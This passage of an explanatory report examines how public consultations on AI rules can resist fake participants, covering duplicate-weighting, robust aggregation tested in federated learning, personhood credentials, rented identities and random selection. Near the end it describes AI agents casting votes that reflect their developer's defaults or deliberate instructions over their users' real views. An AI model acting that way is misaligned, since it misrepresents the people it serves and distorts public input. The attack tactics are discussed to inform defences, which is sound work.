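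Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving similar answers less weight, so that C and its copy count for about as much as C did alone. They proved that adding a near-copy then has little effect on any answer's score. In a small test with language models as the raters, copies affected their method much less than they affected standard training.

The method does nothing about duplicate voters. Its input is a list of comparisons that doesn't identify who made them, and the proof assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population. Fake participants make that assumption false. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer A to B and 250 fake participants choose B, A's win rate falls from 60% to 48%. The method doesn't correct this because it adjusts only for duplicate answers, and neither A nor B has a duplicate.

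The counting rule could still help where fake participants write some of the material. An attacker who floods a dataset with slightly different versions of one answer would gain little.

### Robust averages against real Sybil tactics

Researchers have tested several of these defences against Sybils in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy and sends back the changes, and a central computer combines them. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. After ten rounds of training, Sybils joined and tried to spoil the model.

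In one test, the Sybils trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed, much as a fake rater might choose the worse answer every time. The table shows how often the finished model assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing would score 50%, and the model scored about 87% to 89% without an attack.

| How the computer combined the changes | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
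|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 74% | 25% |
| Average, with a limit on the size of each change | 74% | 20% |
| Median | 88% | 19% |
| Trimmed average | 88% | 19% |
| Krum, which picks the change closest to its neighbours | 89% | 11% |
| FoolsGold, which gives similar participants less weight | 89% | 89% |

The median, the trimmed average and Krum worked when Sybils made up a third of the participants but failed when they made up half. Tertulino and colleagues also supplied these rules with the number of Sybils, which a real organiser would not know. The size limit did little in either case because the Sybils' changes were no larger than those of honest participants.

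A median also helps against dishonest participants who are not Sybils. When the two largest of the ten hospitals reversed their own records, the model's score fell to 41% with a plain average but stayed at 89% with a median.

FoolsGold did best in the table because the Sybils all pursued the same goal and sent similar changes. It also defeated Sybils that sent identical random numbers, even when they made up 60% of the participants.

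But FoolsGold failed when five Sybils each added enough random noise to those numbers. The honest hospitals were all learning the same facts about illness, so they now resembled one another more than the Sybils did, and FoolsGold misclassified them as Sybils. Within 16 rounds, the real Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third to all of it, and the model's score fell to 46%.

Smaller amounts of noise did not get past FoolsGold, but ten Sybils using them reduced the median's score to 50%. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can therefore choose the amount of noise to suit it.

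The comparison with public consultations is loose. A hospital sends thousands of numbers in every round, which makes an attack easier to hide than it would be in a few votes. The researchers also ran each test only three to five times. But the weakness comes from FoolsGold's assumption that Sybils resemble one another more than honest participants do, and a consultation would have to rely on the same assumption.

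### Does penalising agreement punish honest people?

Giving similar participants less weight would often penalise honest people in a consultation, because the organiser is trying to measure agreement. Suppose 600 people want blunt answers and 400 want gentle ones. If the organiser counts each set of identical responses as one voice, the result is a tie. Milder versions distort the result less. The CoVal scoring by Hitzig and colleagues uses the fourth root of the number of raters. If 600 people rated one criterion and 400 rated another equally highly, the first would get only about 11% more weight.

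Comparing answers across many questions is fairer than comparing them on one, but attackers can exploit this method too. Suppose a consultation has 30 yes-or-no questions and an attacker cares about only one. The fakes all vote the same way on that question and at random on the other 29, so any two of them agree on about 15 or 16 answers. Two honest people with similar politics might agree on 25. A similarity rule would then reduce the honest pair's weight but not the fakes', as FoolsGold did with the hospitals.

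The rule is most likely to underweight honest people who have good reasons to give matching answers, such as union members who use their union's template or members of a close religious community. If the rule compares text, people who ask the same chatbot for help with their wording could also count for less. Polis's group-informed consensus has the opposite weakness, because it gives a veto to a small bloc that votes alike.

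Checking accounts that give similar answers is safer than automatically counting them less. If 200 accounts give matching answers, the organiser can contact some of their owners before deciding whether to exclude anyone. This protects honest people who agree, but an attacker who varies the fakes' answers will still escape the check.

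## What do identity checks and random selection add?

Organisers can try to keep fake participants out instead of limiting what those participants can do. They can ask everyone to prove that they are a person who has not already taken part, or they can choose the participants themselves from a list that an attacker cannot add names to.

### One vote each, without names

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person only one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) also requires that nobody be able to link a holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The paper mentions public consultations about AI as a possible use, and some of its authors worked at OpenAI or the Collective Intelligence Project, which both run such consultations.

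Suppose Alice wants to vote in a consultation:

1. **Enrolment.** Alice shows the issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example with her passport. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, and the private key stays on her phone.
2. **Proof.** When Alice votes, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the organiser that she holds the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which.
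3. **A code that reveals reuse.** Her phone also calculates a code from her private key and the name of the consultation. If she votes again, the codes match and the organiser rejects the second vote.

In a simple version,

code = hash(private key, name of the consultation)

where a hash is a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The proof must also show that the code came from the same private key, or Alice could invent a new code for every vote. Another consultation has another name, which produces an unrelated code, so the two organisers cannot tell that Alice took part in both. Cryptographers call such a code a nullifier, and they developed similar methods to stop people spending the same electronic coin twice.

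The organiser decides how far the limit extends by choosing the name. If each question has its own name, each person can answer it once, and the organiser cannot link one person's answers. But Polis then could not sort people into opinion groups, because it needs to know which votes came from the same person.

People could get around the limit by replacing their credentials. If Alice loses her phone and gets a new key, her new code won't match her old one, so she could vote twice. An organiser could accept only keys that were on the list before voting began, but this would exclude anyone who lost their phone during the vote.

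Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution can exclude someone. Each person could then hold one credential from each issuer. If a consultation accepted credentials from five issuers, 100 people working together could cast 500 votes. If 1,000 honest participants voted once each, the group's share of the votes would rise from 9% to 33%.

An issuer could also cheat by secretly adding keys of its own. If it added 1,000, the organiser would receive 1,000 valid proofs and could not trace them. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits of issuers. These audits matter more here because the system's privacy protections would hide the fraud.

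### World ID and the European wallets

The largest system of this kind is World ID. Its Orb, a spherical camera, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not enrolled before. *World (blockchain)*, an encyclopaedia article, gives about 33 million app users, 15 million of them verified. The verified users are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a random global sample of 1,000 people would include about two of them.

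In October 2026, World opened its identity app to people in more than 150 countries, but they still have to visit an eye-scanning Orb for full proof that they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). The same month, the company began offering World ID to all of Zoom's business customers. Torpey (2026) reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World would put Orbs in clients' offices.

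Regulators and a court have also acted against World. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, calling its collection of images excessive. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and the Philippines' privacy regulator told it to cease operations. Both found that rewards in World's cryptocurrency had undermined people's consent.

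European governments are building an alternative based on official identity documents. Every EU country is supposed to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores documents and confirms facts about the holder, by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 had launched one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, which may explain why he discounted the early launches.

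A wallet that confirms someone's name would stop them from voting twice but would also identify them. To keep the vote anonymous, the wallet would have to produce a code like Alice's. Latvia's wallet will be optional, so a consultation that required one would exclude everyone who chose not to install it.

No AI developer appears to have required a personhood credential in a public consultation so far.

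### What does one more identity cost?

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging these services by what an attacker pays for each identity after the first. Ideally, the first would be free and a second impossible to get at any price. No real check achieves this, and those that come closest tend to exclude more people or require more trust.

| Check | How an attacker gets another identity | Who is excluded | Privacy | Who has to be trusted |
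|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Rents a virtual number | People without their own number | Sites can use the number to track people | Phone companies |
| Photo of an ID document | Forges or buys an image | People without documents | Poor if the checker keeps copies | The checking company |
| ID document with a chip | Borrows or buys a real document | People without such documents | Good if the issuer passes on only a proof | The government |
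| Iris or fingerprint scan | Pays another person to enrol | People who refuse or live far from a scanner | Sensitive, and nobody can replace a leaked iris | The issuer and the scanner's maker |
| In-person event | Pays another person to attend | People who cannot travel at that time | Good, since nobody has to give a name | The organisers at every site |
| Deposit | Risks losing the money | People with little money | Depends on how people pay | Whoever decides which accounts are fake |

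Phone checks are the weakest identity checks. Adler and colleagues point out that virtual numbers are easy to get, and that phone numbers, email addresses and security keys are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

Photographs of documents are also becoming less reliable, because AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and attackers can buy pictures of real people with their passports. Images collected for identity checks can themselves be stolen, as McConvey (2026) reported in September in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*. A chip in the document is safer than a photograph because it carries a digital signature that the organiser can check. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics.

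Iris and fingerprint scans can in principle reach more people, since almost everyone has irises or fingerprints. But the issuer must protect the scans and persuade people that the scanner has no hidden functions. Trust would be an especially sensitive issue if OpenAI used World ID in a consultation, because Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded World.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* discusses "pseudonym parties", which use the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. People gather at events in different towns, and each receives one anonymous token. The events have to happen simultaneously so that no one can attend several, and the organisers at each site must be honest about how many tokens they hand out.

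An attacker gets most of their deposits back if the organiser catches few of their fakes. Suppose each participant deposits $100 and the organiser catches 5% of fakes. An attacker needs 111 fakes to make up a tenth of the total alongside 1,000 honest participants. They would have to deposit $11,100 but would expect to lose only $555. The deposit also excludes honest people who cannot spare $100 for a month.

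### Renting real people

An attacker can pay people to pass even a perfect test for being human. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain network that paid verified members in its own currency. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. This nearly met Douceur's condition that a system must test every identity at once.

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that the tests stopped bots from creating fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, though today's AI models might do better than those bots. From anecdotal evidence, they estimated that one person could pass two tests at once, or very rarely three.

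But operators began paying people to solve the puzzles, and kept the private keys to those people's accounts. One operator in Russia said he had found more than 500 people willing to solve puzzles for pay or recruit others. Another in Indonesia had more than 1,400 such accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all Idena accounts, and three controlled about 19%.

People may have joined some of these groups voluntarily, since running an account was a nuisance and an operator could do it more efficiently. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell from payment records alone which groups were voluntary. This matters less for a vote, because whoever holds 1,400 keys can cast 1,400 votes in either case.

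Idena had tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone who withdrew that money destroyed the account's verified status, so a seller could take the buyer's money, withdraw the locked earnings and leave the buyer with nothing. This discouraged sales but not rentals, in which the operator kept paying the person to come back and solve the puzzles. The median reward was $14 a session, in countries where Ohlhaver and colleagues put typical earnings at $0.72 to $2.18 an hour. Operators could therefore pay well by local standards and still profit.

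Two of the paper's three authors own Idena's currency, and one of them founded the network, so they had little to gain from exaggerating its failure.

World ID has had a similar problem. Before its launch in 2023, The Block relayed a report that people in China were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The company behind World ID acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which one person enrolled but the credential went to another person's app. At $30 each, the 111 identities in the deposit example would cost $3,330, and the 1,000 needed for half of all votes would cost $30,000. Prices may be very different now, but a company with a commercial interest in a model's rules could afford much more than $30,000.

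Checking holders again when they vote would make a sold credential harder to use. Torpey describes how World's system for Zoom compares a new selfie with the Orb's photograph and the live video. A buyer on another continent would fail that test. But a holder who rents out a credential could take the selfie and then hand over the phone, much as Idena's members came back to solve their puzzles.

Credentials still make a large attack harder. An attacker with a language model can create 1,000 personas alone, but to rent 1,000 credentials, the attacker must find and pay 1,000 people, any of whom might report the scheme.

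### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid proof shows that someone had access to a credential that nobody had yet used in that consultation. The holder may not have written the answer or even read the question. They may also have sold their vote but kept the credential, which would still look normal.

An organiser can accidentally make vote-buying easier by publishing each answer with its code, because a seller can then recalculate the code in front of a buyer to prove which answer is theirs. Publishing answers without codes removes this proof, although a buyer can still watch the seller vote.

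Holders can also hand the task to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues regard some delegation as useful, because a credential could show that an agent represents a real person without revealing who. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include verification of AI agents. An agent's answer might therefore soon come with a credential by design.

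### Is it a fault if an agent answers for one person?

People who each send one agent are still honest participants, like people who use a chatbot to help them write. Some could not otherwise take part because of a disability, a language barrier or a lack of time. Adler and colleagues describe a man who can speak fluently again only with an AI-generated voice, and whom companies keep mistaking for a scammer.

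Whether an agent's response is useful depends on what the organiser wants to know. If the organiser asks whether someone prefers blunt or gentle answers, an agent that asks its user and passes on the reply does no harm. An agent that guesses is worse, and many agents guessing in the same way can change the result.

Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split between two rules, and 400 of them use the same agent. The agent reports their real view 80% of the time and otherwise picks the first rule. Support for that rule rises from 50% to 60% among the 400 and to 54% overall. The agent's default has broken the tie, even though all 1,000 people are real and consented.

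This is a particular problem when the consultation is about AI. If the agent runs on the developer's own model, its guesses may reflect the rules the developer trained it to follow, and the developer may then mistake those guesses for public approval.

The company behind the agent could also do this deliberately. If it instructed the agent to favour one rule regardless of what its users wanted, it would control hundreds of votes. This would be very close to a Sybil attack, even though every credential would be genuine.

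It is therefore acceptable for a consenting person to have one agent state simple preferences for them, provided that they see and approve the answer. Using an agent is a problem in personal testimony and in ratings, where the developer is paying for a human reaction to two pieces of text. Organisers could ask participants to disclose which agent they used, then report the results with and without those answers. Some people would not disclose this, but a ban would be at least as hard to enforce.

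### Drawing names from a register

Random selection removes much of the advantage of having many accounts. Suppose an organiser draws n people from an independent population register of N names, and an attacker controls a of those names. The attacker can expect to control

n × a / N

of the people drawn. If the organiser picks 1,000 people from 50 million and the attacker has 100 accomplices on the register, the expected number is 0.002. Opening a million social media accounts adds nothing, because they are not on the register.

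The protection comes from the register, so it disappears if the organiser draws names from a list that anyone can join. If 9,000 honest people and 1,000 fake personas volunteer online, a random draw of 100 would include about ten fakes, the same share as in the list. A survey panel is also open to sign-ups, so its recruitment checks matter a great deal.

Balancing a sample drawn from an open list can let in more fakes, because an attacker can give personas whatever ages and addresses the organiser is short of. If an organiser reserves ten places for rural people over 75, and the volunteers claiming to fit that description are 20 real people and 80 fakes, about eight of the ten places will go to fakes.

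Registers also have gaps. An electoral roll omits many migrants, and a list of addresses omits people without a home. Registers may also list people who have died or moved, so an organiser should check who has replied.

### When most people don't reply

Low response rates give an attacker back some influence. If the attacker controls a share f of the register and always replies, while honest people reply at a rate r, the attacker's share of replies is

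f / (f + (1 − f)r)

If an attacker controls one in 10,000 of the names eligible for selection and answers every invitation, while only 5% of honest people respond, the attacker supplies about 0.2% of the responses. That is almost twenty times the attacker's share of the names, but it still gives the attacker very little influence.

Bias in which honest people reply is a bigger danger. If the public is evenly divided about a rule, but 6% of its supporters reply and only 4% of its opponents do, the organiser will find 60% support. Matching the sample to the population by age and region will correct this only to the extent that age and region explain who replied.

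Fake participants can also get in through unused invitations. If the organiser posts each person a code for an online questionnaire, someone who doesn't want to take part can sell theirs. Keeping the recipients' names secret makes it harder for buyers to find them, and checking identity at login makes a bought code harder to use.

### What assemblies cost, and those held on AI

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people meet to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Climate Assembly UK, which the British Parliament commissioned, shows the effort involved. In 2019, its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered, a response of roughly 6%. The organisers then chose a group of volunteers that matched the population on several traits. The 108 members met over six weekends in 2020, and the budget was £520,000, or about £4,800 per member.

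Inviting people by post to fill in an online questionnaire is much cheaper. At a 5% response rate, getting 1,000 responses takes 20,000 letters, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed $2 each. However, the organiser loses the discussion and some certainty about who answered.

Several assemblies and similar events have dealt with AI:

- In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the British public together around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit.
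- In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI policy.
- In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran online discussions about AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

Of the three events, Meta's is the closest to the consultations AI developers run, and it shows that video can involve far more people than a meeting room. But seeing someone on video is weaker evidence that they are real than it used to be. World's advertising cites a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. If participants were drawn from a register, an impostor could take the place of someone listed but could not add an extra person, whereas with an open list an attacker could send a convincing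 fake for every account it had.

Small assemblies are better suited to drafting rules than to measuring opinion. With 60 members, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 13 percentage points, even if everyone invited agrees to come. A developer could ask an assembly to write a set of rules and then poll a larger random sample on the disputed ones. Neither group could supply the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a large ratings dataset, so developers would still depend on hired workers and users for ratings.
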